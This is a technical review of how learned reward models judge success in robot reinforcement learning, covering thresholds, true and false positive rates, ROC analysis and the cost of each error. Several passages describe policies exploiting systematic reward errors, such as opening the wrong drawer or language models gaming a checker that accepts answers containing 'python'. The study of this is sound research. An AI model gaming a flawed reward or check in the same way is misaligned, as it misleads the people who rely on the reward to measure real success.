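The work by Luo and colleagues is a good example of how to evaluate trained policies. They take outcomes from simulator state, and they label and score every attempt in the same way, whatever reward the model gave it. They also repeat training from the same starting policy and include runs with true completion as the reward, to show what the same algorithm does with correct feedback. They test each policy on the same fixed set of starting conditions, so they can follow individual cases. In one set of five runs, among attempts that had previously failed but were not wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

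For verdicts given during training, a useful log would have one row per attempt, containing:

- the reward model's name, size and version, and the rule that turns its score into a verdict;
- the raw score at every check, and the step at which the model declared success, if it did;
- the ground-truth outcome at that step and at the end, with the type of failure, from someone who hasn't seen the score;
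- how far training had got, so that others can compute the four counts separately for early and late attempts;
- the video, so that a different reward model can judge the same attempt later.

Anyone can compute TPR, FPR and precision from such a log, and recompute them if they disagree about what counts as success. A paper should publish all four counts, even when one of them is zero. It should also give the number of training runs, because 20 trials of one trained policy are very different evidence from 20 trials spread over five.

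When a reward model accepts no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how many real failures it judged. To show with 95% confidence that its FPR is below 5%, the model must judge 59 real failures without accepting any, and to show that the FPR is below 1%, it must judge 299. One run of the bowl task can't supply that many full-length failures, so a claim that a model almost never accepts a failure requires several runs or a much longer one.

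If the reward model can end attempts, the log should also include some that it wasn't allowed to end. For example, in a fifth of attempts, chosen at random beforehand, the loop could record the success verdict but let the robot continue until the time limit. Some of those attempts would end with the bowl on the table and others with a cup there, and comparing the two groups would show how many of the false positives were merely early.

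## Turning a score into a verdict: thresholds set by hand

Robometer outputs a probability and RoboReward outputs a score from 1 to 5, so a researcher has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which an attempt counts as a success. True and false positive rates depend on both the reward model and its threshold, so the same model can look strict at one threshold and lenient at another.

### How the two error rates trade off

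Suppose a model scores ten drawer attempts, of which five really succeeded:

| Outcome | Scores |
|---|---|
| Real success | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 |
| Real failure | 0.75, 0.62, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05 |

Successes mostly score higher, but the two groups overlap, so every cut-off makes some mistakes:

| Success if the score is above | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
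| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

Lowering the cut-off can only add acceptances, so neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate falls down the table. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.50 adds the success at 0.55 and no failures, but with ten attempts that is luck. Someone who tunes a cut-off on a small sample will tend to find gains like this one that don't recur in the next sample.

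Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every cut-off gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). It runs from a cut-off so high that the model accepts nothing to one so low that it accepts everything. Random scores would give a diagonal line. The height of the curve above that diagonal is *Youden's index*, or J, which equals the TPR minus the FPR. People often choose the cut-off with the highest J. Here J is 0.4 in all four rows, so the choice between them has to depend on which error does more harm.

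The area under the curve, or *AUROC*, summarises the model's performance without a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. The ten attempts make 25 pairs of one success and one failure, and the success has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. A perfect model gets 1, random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a model that tends to rank failures above successes gets less than 0.5.

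### Where 0.6 and 5 out of 5 come from

Liang and colleagues set the cut-off for Robometer at above 0.6 during online learning and at 0.5 or more in their test on 100 recorded attempts.

That offline test also had a second rule, which flagged a failure if the correlation between Robometer's progress estimates and time fell too low over a short sliding window (below −0.5 in the paper's worked examples). An attempt with a success probability under 0.5 still passed if this rule didn't flag it. The test's TPR of 70% and FPR of 23% therefore measure the two rules combined, so we can't use them to work out how often the 0.6 rule is wrong.

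Liang and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.6 when they state the rule. They present their failure detector's lack of task-specific thresholds as an advantage, and it is convenient, because nobody has to label attempts at a new task before starting. But the same threshold can give different error rates on different tasks.

It's tempting to read 0.6 as "60% likely to be done". The training method makes this reading doubtful. Most of the frames in a video show an unfinished task, so the success loss gives finished frames extra weight to balance the two classes. If p is the true probability that a frame shows a finished task, a well-fitted model will output a different number, q, where

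q / (1 − q) = (p / (1 − p)) × (unfinished frames / finished frames)

If, for example, one labelled frame in eight showed a finished task, the last ratio would be 7, and an output of 0.6 would correspond to a true probability of about 18%. The output will be higher than the true probability whenever finished frames are the minority. Even so, 0.6 may still be a good cut-off, because a cut-off on a badly scaled output can work very well if someone chose it by counting the errors on either side.

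The RoboReward rule is better justified, because 5 is the only score on its scale for an attempt that meets every requirement. Liang and colleagues introduced the rule because they needed a yes-or-no verdict. When Lee and colleagues trained a robot with RoboReward, they used the score itself as the reward, without a pass mark.

A score of 5 is also the strictest cut-off available. RoboReward made its 45 false positives on the bowl task at that setting, so no stricter cut-off could have removed them. Luo and colleagues used the larger RoboReward to compute an expected score, which is finer-grained, but on their drawer task it averaged 0.95 for both successes and wrong-object failures, so more precision probably wouldn't have helped much there.

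### Robometer's rule on the drawer task

Luo and colleagues also checked what Robometer's published rule would have done on 4,464 simulated drawer attempts. In these runs the main policy stayed frozen, and a small trained selector chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns for it, with Robometer's success probability as the reward. Robometer scored eight frames of each attempt, spread evenly from the first step to the last. The team then recorded whether the probability ever passed 0.6, and when:

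| Outcome | Attempts | Accepted by the 0.6 rule | Average step of acceptance (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,009 | 73.4% | 295 |
| Wrong-object failure | 1,130 | 89.4% | 236 |
| Other failure | 1,325 | 1.6% | 297 |

Pooling the two kinds of failure gives an FPR of 42%, which describes neither kind well. The rule almost never accepted an attempt in which no drawer opened far enough, and about 98% of its false positives were attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

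The rule usually accepted real successes only at the last frame, but it accepted wrong-object failures about 60 steps sooner. This may be because the upper drawer starts partly open in this task, so a robot pulling on it needs less time to make the drawer look open.

The recipe penalises each step, so with a progress estimate around 0.5, ending 59 steps sooner saves about 30 points. Wrong-drawer attempts therefore score higher both because the recipe accepts them more often and because it accepts them earlier. When Luo and colleagues ranked attempts by the success probability at the last frame, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.195. Ranking by the recipe's total reward, which reflects both effects, lowered it to 0.125, so a random success beat a random wrong-object failure only one time in eight. Policies that they trained on the recipe did open the wrong drawer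 more often.

A different cut-off wouldn't have fixed this. When Luo and colleagues tried 0.5 and 0.7, the total reward's AUROC was 0.152 and 0.120, respectively.

A cut-off can't change the order of the scores. If a wrong-object failure scores 0.9 and a success scores 0.8, every cut-off that rejects the failure also rejects the success. In the ten-attempt example, a cut-off that rejects the failure at 0.75 also rejects the successes at 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so better-calibrated probabilities would have the same problem. Accepting low scores instead of high ones would be even worse, because the lowest scores go to attempts where very little happened. Fixing the problem requires scores that reflect information the current ones don't, such as which drawer moved.

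The 89% comes from attempts made while Robometer's rewards were influencing the selector's choices. Wrong-object failures from an untrained policy might produce false positives less often. But attempts like these are the relevant ones for judging a reward model in online learning.

### Checking many times in one attempt

So far each attempt has had one score. When a loop queries the model throughout an attempt, the first yes decides the outcome. If the chance of a wrong yes at each check is p, and the n checks are independent, the chance of at least one wrong yes is

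1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 30 checks in a full-length bowl attempt and p at 1%, the model would accept 26% of failed attempts. For it to accept only 5%, p would have to be about 0.17%.

Real checks aren't independent. At each check, Robometer rates a sample of frames from the video so far, always including the first frame and the current one. Neighbouring checks show nearly the same scene, so the model will tend to repeat its mistakes. If every block of five consecutive checks gave the same verdict, a failed attempt would have only six independent chances of being marked a success, and the 26% would drop to about 6%. At the extreme, the model might mark the same one in a hundred failed attempts as a success at every check, and never make that mistake on the rest. The false positive rate per attempt would then be 1%, the same as the rate per check.

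At the other extreme, if no failed attempt got more than one wrong yes, 30% of failed attempts would get one. So a 1% error rate per check is compatible with anything from 1% to 30% per attempt, and the only way to find the actual rate is to count the failed attempts that got at least one wrong yes.

One safeguard is to count an attempt as a success only if the score stays above the threshold for several checks in a row. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the lowest score over a short window at the end of an attempt, so that one stray frame can't produce a success. If errors are independent, requiring two positive checks in a row would cut the 26% to about 0.3%. But this doesn't help when a cup looks like a bowl in every frame. It also loses some true positives. If the model recognises a finished task in 90% of checks, independently, it will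 do so three times in a row only 73% of the time.

A loop that stops at the first yes accepts every attempt whose highest score reaches the cut-off. Its ROC curve should therefore use the highest score from each attempt, not the score at the last frame. A cut-off chosen from final frames will be too lenient when the loop applies it at every step, because each extra check can add acceptances but never remove them.

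*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the model Flamingo to answer whether a short clip showed a completed task. The rule for combining its answers depended on the task. For tasks in a simulated house, where success could be behaviour that leaves no trace, an attempt counted as a success if the model answered yes for any clip. For a robot arm inserting and removing gears, the paper used only the first and last clips, and an attempt counted as a success if the task was unfinished in the first and finished in the last.

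The rule makes only two checks, so errors have few chances to add up, and it also handles a gear that falls out again. The team compared Flamingo with a simpler image classifier that used the first and last frames in the same way, and found that adding more frames didn't improve its accuracy. However, a rule based on the last clip can't end an attempt early.

When an attempt ends at the first yes, its log can be used to test lower cut-offs but not higher ones. Suppose the loop stops an attempt at step 80, when the score reaches 0.63. A researcher can work out from the log what a cut-off of 0.5 would have done, because the score must have reached 0.5 by then. But the researcher can't tell whether or when the score would have reached 0.7. A team that is unsure which cut-off to use should therefore start with a high one, so that the log contains the data needed to test lower ones.

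The drawer attempts don't have this gap, because Luo and colleagues let all of them run for 300 steps and applied the rule afterwards. The wrong-object false positives, which the rule accepted at around step 236, were still failures at step 300.

### Alternatives to a hand-set cut-off

The most direct alternative is to choose the cut-off from labelled attempts. Schaffer and colleagues describe a method that would store images of the final state from successful demonstrations and convert each into a list of numbers with the robot policy's own image encoder. It would score a new attempt by how close its final image is to the nearest stored ones. For each task, they would set the cut-off to accept a chosen share of successes held out of the store. They would use separate failures and near misses only to measure the false positive rate.

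Setting the cut-off from held-out successes controls the TPR and needs few examples. If the cut-off is the lowest score among 20 held-out successes, a new success from the same source has only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below it, whichever reward model is used. This may not hold for a robot that learns by trial and error, because the held-out successes are demonstrations by a person, and the robot may finish the task with the object at another angle or the arm somewhere else in the picture.

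This method does not control the FPR. In the ten-attempt example, a cut-off low enough to accept all five successes also accepts three of the five failures. The team can measure the FPR on held-out failures, but doing so doesn't lower it. Schaffer and colleagues also describe a variant that uses some labelled failures to choose the cut-off. This can find a better point on the ROC curve but can't change the curve itself.

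The paper is a proposal and has no results for any of this yet. Its measurements are of the existing robot, which learned from demonstrations and put a cube into a container in 28 of 50 trials. The planned tests look well chosen because they include cubes beside the container, cubes still held above it, and the wrong object inside it.

A paper can also report results without a cut-off. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) asks a general vision-language model whether a video shows the completed task, and bases a score on the probability of the answer "True". It reports how well the score detects success only as areas under curves, with an AUROC of up to 0.965 on 279 recorded attempts. This makes comparisons between models fair, because no model gains from a lucky cut-off, but someone building a training loop still has to choose a cut-off.

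That takes some extra work with Chen and colleagues' score, which is the sum of two standardised measurements. Standardising a measurement means subtracting its average over all the attempts in the test and dividing by its spread. A robot that has just finished one attempt has no set of attempts to compare it with. An engineer could fix the averages and spreads in advance from older recordings, but would then need a calibration set again and would have to check that it still resembles what the robot does.

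AUROC can also hide the part of the curve that matters most. Consider two models that both have an AUROC of 0.9:

- The first ranks 10% of failures above every success, and the other 90% below every success.
- The second ranks 90% of successes above every failure, and the other 10% below every failure.

At an FPR of zero, the second model accepts 90% of successes and the first accepts none. When real successes are rare, a training loop needs a very low FPR, so the second model would be far more useful. A reward model that mistakes only wrong-object failures for successes would look roughly like the first model.

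A third approach is to skip the verdict and use the score as the reward. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict either success or progress on three simulated tasks, then trained policies on its predictions. Policies learned clearly more slowly from the predicted yes-or-no rewards than from the predicted progress scores. True yes-or-no rewards from the simulator worked well, so the slower learning seems to have come from errors in the predicted verdicts rather than from the yes-or-no format.

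A graded reward softens errors near the cut-off, since attempts scoring 0.59 and 0.61 earn almost the same, but it keeps any mistakes in how the scores rank attempts. Robometer's raw success probability, which Luo and colleagues used as the reward, averaged 0.64 on successes, 0.61 on wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts by their starting policy. A robot that opened the wrong drawer therefore earned, on average, about 95% of the reward for opening the right one. Deciding when to end an attempt, or when to move on from the corn to the lid, also requires a yes or a no, so a loop that makes those decisions still needs a cut-off.

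### Cut-offs while the policy changes

A cut-off that works on the starting policy's attempts might not work on attempts made later in training. To test this directly, one would fix a cut-off at the start, label attempts throughout training, and track both error rates. The available evidence is less direct.

Du and colleagues tested their detector in the simulated house on new agents' attempts at familiar tasks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of failures it rejects, was 85.0%, compared with 83.4% on held-out attempts from the original data, so new behaviour alone didn't lower its accuracy. But Du and colleagues don't say these agents were trained on the detector's verdicts. Such training would reward an agent for every false positive, which would encourage more of them.

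The gear experiments show that a classifier with a fixed cut-off can fail badly when the camera changes. The simpler image classifier used a cut-off of 0.5. When the team switched to a camera on the other side of the basket, its balanced accuracy on inserting the medium gear fell from 98.4% to 53.1%, which is close to guessing. Flamingo's fell only from 94.4% to 89.8%. Accuracy at one cut-off can't show whether the simpler classifier could no longer tell the images apart or whether its scores had all shifted to one side of 0.5. A new cut-off would fix only the second problem, which is a good reason to publish the AUROC alongside the two error rates.

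The drawer results suggest that error rates can also drift because the robot starts to fail in different ways, even if the model scores each kind of attempt as before. Suppose the 0.6 rule accepts 89.4% of wrong-object failures and 1.6% of other failures, both before and after training. Before training, 17% of the policy's failures were wrong-object failures, so the overall FPR would be about 17%. After training on Robometer's success probability, about a third were, and the FPR would nearly double to about 31%.

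This calculation uses the acceptance rates from the runs with the frozen policy, so its figures are approximate. It also assumes that scores within each group stay the same, which is at least plausible. When Luo and colleagues pooled the starting policy's attempts with those of six trained policies, the average score was 0.68 for successes and 0.62 for wrong-object failures, close to the 0.64 and 0.61 at the start.

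There is a larger gap in Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures, which was 0.850 on the starting policy and 0.603 on the 4,464 attempts with the trained selectors. Some of this drop may be drift during training, but the two sets come from different training methods, so the comparison can't show how much.

Comparing the FPR on early and late attempts within each kind of failure would distinguish these two kinds of drift. If the rates within each kind have changed, the cut-off needs rechecking. If only the mix of failures has changed, a new cut-off will help only if the model still ranks successes above the failures that have become common.

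## What each kind of error does to learning

Moving a cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, so whoever sets it needs to know which kind does more harm. Experiments with simulated agents and robots mostly suggest that false positives do, though missed successes are worse in some situations. These results conflict with a simple argument that neither kind is worse and that only the difference between the TPR and the FPR matters.

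### The case for treating the errors alike

Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the reward model accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. Successful attempts then earn the TPR on average, because that is the share of them that the model accepts, and failed attempts earn the FPR. The expected gap between a good attempt and a bad one is

TPR − FPR = J

which is Youden's index. The imaginary drawer model, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, has a J of about 0.7. So does a model that accepts 70% of successes and no failures, and so does one that accepts every success and 30% of failures.

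The same reasoning works for a whole policy. If a share s of its attempts succeed, its average reward is

s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR = FPR + J × s

The policy can't change the FPR in this formula, so as long as J is positive, the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest success rate. Errors still reduce how much reward a policy gains by succeeding more often. Gupta and Joshi (2026) derive the same relation in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of language models trained with imperfect checkers. They add that many algorithms subtract the average reward, which removes the constant FPR term.

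All of this assumes the true and false positive rates are fixed. If the policy can move towards failures that the reward model accepts more often, the false positive rate is no longer constant.

### Learning, drift and unlearning

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how J affects training. They developed the theory for language models trained with an algorithm called GRPO on problems with checkable solutions. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive results more likely.

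If p is the share of answers that are wrong, the theory gives its rate of change as

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive while the model gets some answers right and some wrong, so the sign of J decides what happens:

- If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and accuracy climbs towards 100%.
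- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and accuracy drifts.
- If J is negative, the model unlearns, and wrong answers take over.

The title refers to the case where J is positive, in which errors change the speed of learning but not its final result. By the paper's estimate, training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and flipped the results of the tests at random. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. Each row below is an average of five runs of 1,410 updates:

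| J | False positive rate | Share of successes missed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The order fits the theory, and the collapse when J is just below zero is striking. But of the two rows with a J of 0.3, the one with more false positives did worse.

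The formula can account for this because σ depends on which errors the checker makes. If the checker accepts a share q of all answers, σ² is q(1 − q). At a success rate of 12.8%, missing 70% of successes makes acceptances rare and σ small, while accepting 70% of failures makes σ large. J/σ is about 1.6 with the missed successes and 0.7 with the accepted failures, so learning should start more than twice as fast with the missed successes. The measured gains were 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, respectively.

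The theory assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, that the updates are small and use fresh answers, that the model gets at least some answers right to begin with, and that each answer earns one verdict and no other reward. Robot training often breaks the last assumption, as the bowl experiment did by using step penalties and progress rewards. RoboReward's precision in that experiment was lower than the starting policy's success rate. If that success rate applied to the attempts RoboReward judged, its J would be negative, yet the policy improved.

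Language models can also fail to learn when J is positive, even if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for a chosen share of maths questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% accuracy with 40% flipped, against 75.9% with none.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the two rates are known, a simple formula can remove the average effect of the errors:

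corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

A successful attempt has an average reward equal to the TPR, so its average corrected reward is (TPR − FPR)/J = 1. For a failed attempt, the average is (FPR − FPR)/J = 0. The corrected reward is therefore *unbiased*, meaning it equals the true reward on average. With the drawer model's rates, an accepted attempt would earn about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14.

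Wang, Liu and Li (2018) present the correction for any two reward values in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* and extend it to more than two. They credit the idea to work by Natarajan and colleagues (2013) on learning from wrongly labelled examples. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, still finds the best policy when it uses the corrected rewards. On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of another algorithm, PPO, by 84.6% with 10% of rewards wrong and by 80.8% with 30% wrong.

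The drawback is that individual rewards vary more, so the algorithm needs more attempts to average them out. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples grows with 1/J², which is about 2 when J is 0.7, 11 when J is 0.3, and 100 when J is 0.1.

When J is positive, the correction does not change which attempts earn more, because it subtracts the same number from every reward and divides them all by the same number. In GRPO, the correction has no effect at all, because the algorithm then subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The correction matters more when the verdict is combined with other rewards. In a loop with step penalties, a J of 0.7 reduces the benefit of succeeding to 70% of what was intended but leaves the penalties unchanged, and dividing by J restores the balance.

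A robotics team also has to estimate the error rates. Wang and colleagues do this by observing the reward for the same situation many times, which works if the errors vary between observations. A reward model will often repeat its mistake when it scores the same video again, so the team would need a person or a simulator to label attempts. Even with correct average rates, wrong-object failures on the drawer task would receive more reward than successes under Robometer's 0.6 rule.

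### Evidence that false positives cost more

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the two errors in video games. It predates RoboReward and Robometer, and its learned reward models mostly measured how similar an agent's behaviour was to a written instruction. To control the errors, the team also built simulated reward models that read the player's position directly from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and fetch a key before opening a door.

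The agents in the table below all learned with PPO and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They differed only in the instruction reward on top of that. The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner:

| Instruction reward | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
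| Small extra rewards for getting near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for later instructions before earlier ones are done | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the last case, the agents kept pursuing the reward for walking left to the door, which they couldn't open without the key.

Huang and colleagues treat the row with no instruction reward as a model that misses every success, and conclude that false positives are much more harmful than missed successes. That comparison depends heavily on the exploration bonus, which was enough to solve the task without any instructions. When they removed the bonus, agents with a perfect instruction reward still succeeded every time, but agents with no instruction reward always failed.

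They also compared removing x% of the rewarded locations with adding a small reward at locations covering x% of the map. The added rewards hurt learning more, but a map has far more unrewarded locations than rewarded ones, so the same percentage probably meant many more errors. The team acknowledges that its tasks have very few rewards and may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

The paper's theoretical argument concerns rewards that serve as estimates of future reward. If the estimate is never too high, it can distort the policy only by a limited amount. If it is too high in some states, the policy may move to those states and reach others that are also overestimated. This shows that the known guarantee of limited distortion fails for overestimates, but not that they always do more harm than underestimates.

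As a remedy, the team rewarded each instruction only once, and only when the similarity score was very high, and reduced the reward for instructions that triggered it often. For one of the learned reward models, this raised the agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5 in a navigation game and from 0.142 to 0.162 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a survival game, the score fell from 9.4 to 8.0 because the agent needs to repeat actions such as drinking.

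Experiments with simulated robots give a cleaner comparison. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) divide each task into steps and have a vision-language model check whether the current step is complete. When the check passes, the robot earns a bonus and the reward switches to the next step. The team set the rate of each error by hand and trained policies on tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm. With no errors, the policies succeeded in 94.0% of trials. Although J was 0.7 in both cases with errors, the policies succeeded in 66.0% of trials when the check rejected 30% of finished steps and in only 21.8% when it accepted 30% of unfinished steps.

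Part of the difference comes from the method, which moves the robot on to the next step after a false acceptance, changing both the reward and the information the policy receives, but leaves everything in place for another check after a false rejection. Repeated checks widen the gap. If errors are independent, five checks of an unfinished step produce at least one false acceptance 83% of the time, but five checks of a finished step all reject it only 0.2% of the time. An equal J per check therefore doesn't mean an equal J per step. With a real vision-language model doing the checking, policies succeeded in 31.4% of Meta-World trials when it checked every 128 simulation steps and in 12.7% when it checked every 16.

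*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots carrying out tasks rather than learning. In its setup, one model issues commands to another, and a success detector decides when a command is finished. Errors in 10% of checks did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false positives hurt performance drastically, probably because the robot moved on too soon, while missed successes hurt it moderately. The paper warns that its errors were independent from one moment to the next. A real detector that misses a finished command may keep missing it for a long time.

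### Demo2Reward: giving up true positives to avoid false ones

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) presents Demo2Reward, a method designed around the idea that false positives matter most. Demo2Reward rewrites the reward model's instruction and leaves the model itself unchanged. The reward model is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, that takes five frames of an attempt and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure.

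The team starts with a few successful demonstrations, three per task in simulation, and labels each moment as finished or unfinished. A demonstration with 100 frames yields 100 clips, each running from the start to a different frame. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and some of the misclassified clips, and proposes a new instruction. The new instruction replaces the old one if it scores better on the clips. After 100 rounds, the instruction stays fixed and policy training begins.

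The score is

TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR, the *true negative rate*, is 1 − FPR. With equal weights the sum would be 1 + J, and the method would simply look for the highest J. With a weight of 0.01, accepting one more percentage point of failures costs as much as missing every success.

An instruction that makes the model answer "no" to everything has a TNR of 100% and a TPR of 0%, so it scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Its J is zero, and a robot could learn nothing from it. Yet it scores higher than any instruction that accepts more than 1% of failures, including the original instruction for placing a can in a container, which scores about 0.75. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it reaches such an instruction, so they run the search ten times, using two sizes of model to propose instructions, and keep the best result.

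The new instructions mostly add conditions. The one for the can requires it to sit fully inside a compartment, with the gripper still and no longer holding it. Some are odd but useful, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because that is how the model perceives it. The paper gives error rates before and after the search for four tasks, from which J follows:

| Task | TPR | FPR | J |
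|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% | 0.739 → 0.688 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% | 0.319 → 0.067 |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% | −0.047 → 0.149 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% | 0 → 0.413 |

The team then trained policies on the model's verdicts, usually with one verdict at the end of each attempt. Policies learned better with the new instructions than with the originals on the square nut and especially on the can. On four Meta-World tasks, including the round nut and the stick, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the result was close to that of training with true rewards. The gains also appeared with a second learning algorithm, and with different instructions from a repeat of the search. RoboReward, also in the comparison,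 didn't produce useful policies in these simulations, possibly because it was trained on videos of real robots.

In the test on a physical robot, a Franka arm started with a lid in its gripper and had 30 steps to put it on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the success rate, averaged over three training runs, was 20% higher with the new instruction than with the original, and about the same as with true rewards. An attempt counted as a success if the gripper came within 2.5 cm horizontally and 3.5 cm vertically of the right position, so the measure didn't directly check that the lid was on the pot.

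### Why learning improved although J fell

The results for the round nut and the stick fit the theory well. J started at or below zero, and the policies improved once it was positive. In an earlier demonstration on the round nut, with a verdict at every step, the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

The results for the can and the square nut are harder to explain. J fell for both, by almost 80% for the square nut, but the policies learned better.

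This is not a refutation, because the error rates come from clips of three demonstrations and not from the policy's own attempts. Every failure clip is the beginning of a success, so none shows a dropped can or a can in the wrong compartment. The search also chose its instructions using the same clips, which makes the rates look better than they would on new clips. There are also few clips. A TPR of 68.8% would fit 11 of 16 finished clips, in which case one clip would change J by 0.06, more than the whole drop in J on the can task.

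J could easily have risen on the robot's own attempts. If half of the policy's failures ended with the can held above the container, and the reward model accepted all of those under the original instruction, its FPR would be at least 50% and its J at most 0.5.

Still, there are reasons to expect better learning even if the rates in the table were exactly right. One is that successes are rare at the start. J measures the gap between good and bad attempts, but a learner also has to pick out that gap from the variation in the rewards, which is why the formula of Rad and colleagues divides J by σ. For the two can instructions, J/σ would be:

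| Real success rate | Original instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 1.4 |

At a success rate of 5%, only 17% of the attempts that the original instruction accepts are real successes, and the new instruction gives a signal more than twice as strong. The two signals are equally strong at a success rate of about 44%, and above that the original instruction is better. Gumbsch and colleagues didn't use GRPO, so the exact numbers don't carry over, but other algorithms also have to separate a few real successes from many false ones.

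Another reason is that a policy can learn to exploit some errors. It can't do this with random errors, but if the reward model always accepts a can held over the container, the policy can learn to hold it there. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows the difference with language models solving arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker, but only 0.6% with one that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". When the checker accepted such answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the error.

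The 50% result makes sense because reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns more than the policy's current average. If the model accepts a failure half the time, training tends to favour that failure when the policy earns a reward on 15% of its attempts, but not when it earns one on 80%. In the 80% condition, one run headed towards collapse and began to recover after about 100 steps. A robot that starts with few successes may learn to repeat even a failure that the model accepts only sometimes.

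Repeatable errors don't always spread. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small language models on programming problems whose tests accept certain wrong programs every time. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but models trained on stricter tests solved only 0.2 points more of the held-out problems. The share of false positives was already at its usual level in the first few steps and didn't grow during the 400 steps of training. The models apparently made mistakes they would have made anyway. This suggests that a false positive does the most damage when the policy can easily repeat the same failure, such as holding a can in the air, which is easier than placing it.

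Timing also matters, and J doesn't measure it. A robot usually passes through several states that look nearly finished before it finishes, so a false positive tends to come sooner than a true one. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives 40 steps earlier is worth about 1.5 times as much. In the main simulated experiments of Gumbsch and colleagues, the model checked for success only at the end of each fixed-length attempt, so early reward can't explain those results. Early reward probably did contribute to the failure on the round nut when the model checked at every step.

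### When missed successes do more harm

A robot can't learn to succeed from a reward model that never rewards its successes. With the original instruction for the stick task, the reward model produced no false positives but missed every success. All of the improvement over that instruction came from recognising some of the successes.

Short training runs make this more likely, and a low FPR doesn't help if the run ends before the first true positive. The bowl run had room for about 42 full-length attempts. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 12% chance that all 42 fail. With a TPR of 68.8%, the chance that the policy never earns a reward for a real success rises to 23%. With the 6.7% TPR from the square nut, it is 87%.

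The square-nut policy probably managed to learn because it had help from demonstrations. Its learning algorithm begins with a policy that imitates people, so successes aren't especially rare. The other algorithm that Gumbsch and colleagues used takes half of every training batch from demonstrations, which are already labelled. With either algorithm, the robot still has something to learn from when the reward model is very strict. A robot that starts from scratch would probably need a more lenient reward model.

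Which successes the model misses also matters. If it rejects a random third of them, the robot has to practise longer. If it rejects every success of a certain kind, such as a bowl placed upside down, the policy will learn to avoid that kind, which does little harm as long as it can succeed in another way. But if the robot can produce only the rejected kind, the TPR for that robot is zero, even if it was high on the test set. A model can miss even an obvious success. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a robot pulls a drawer open and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scores the attempt 2 out of 5.

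Misses may also be most common where successes are most valuable. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker for language models that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest. A robot reward model with the same tendency would have a good average TPR because of the easy tasks, but it would often withhold rewards for the robot's rare successes on hard tasks.

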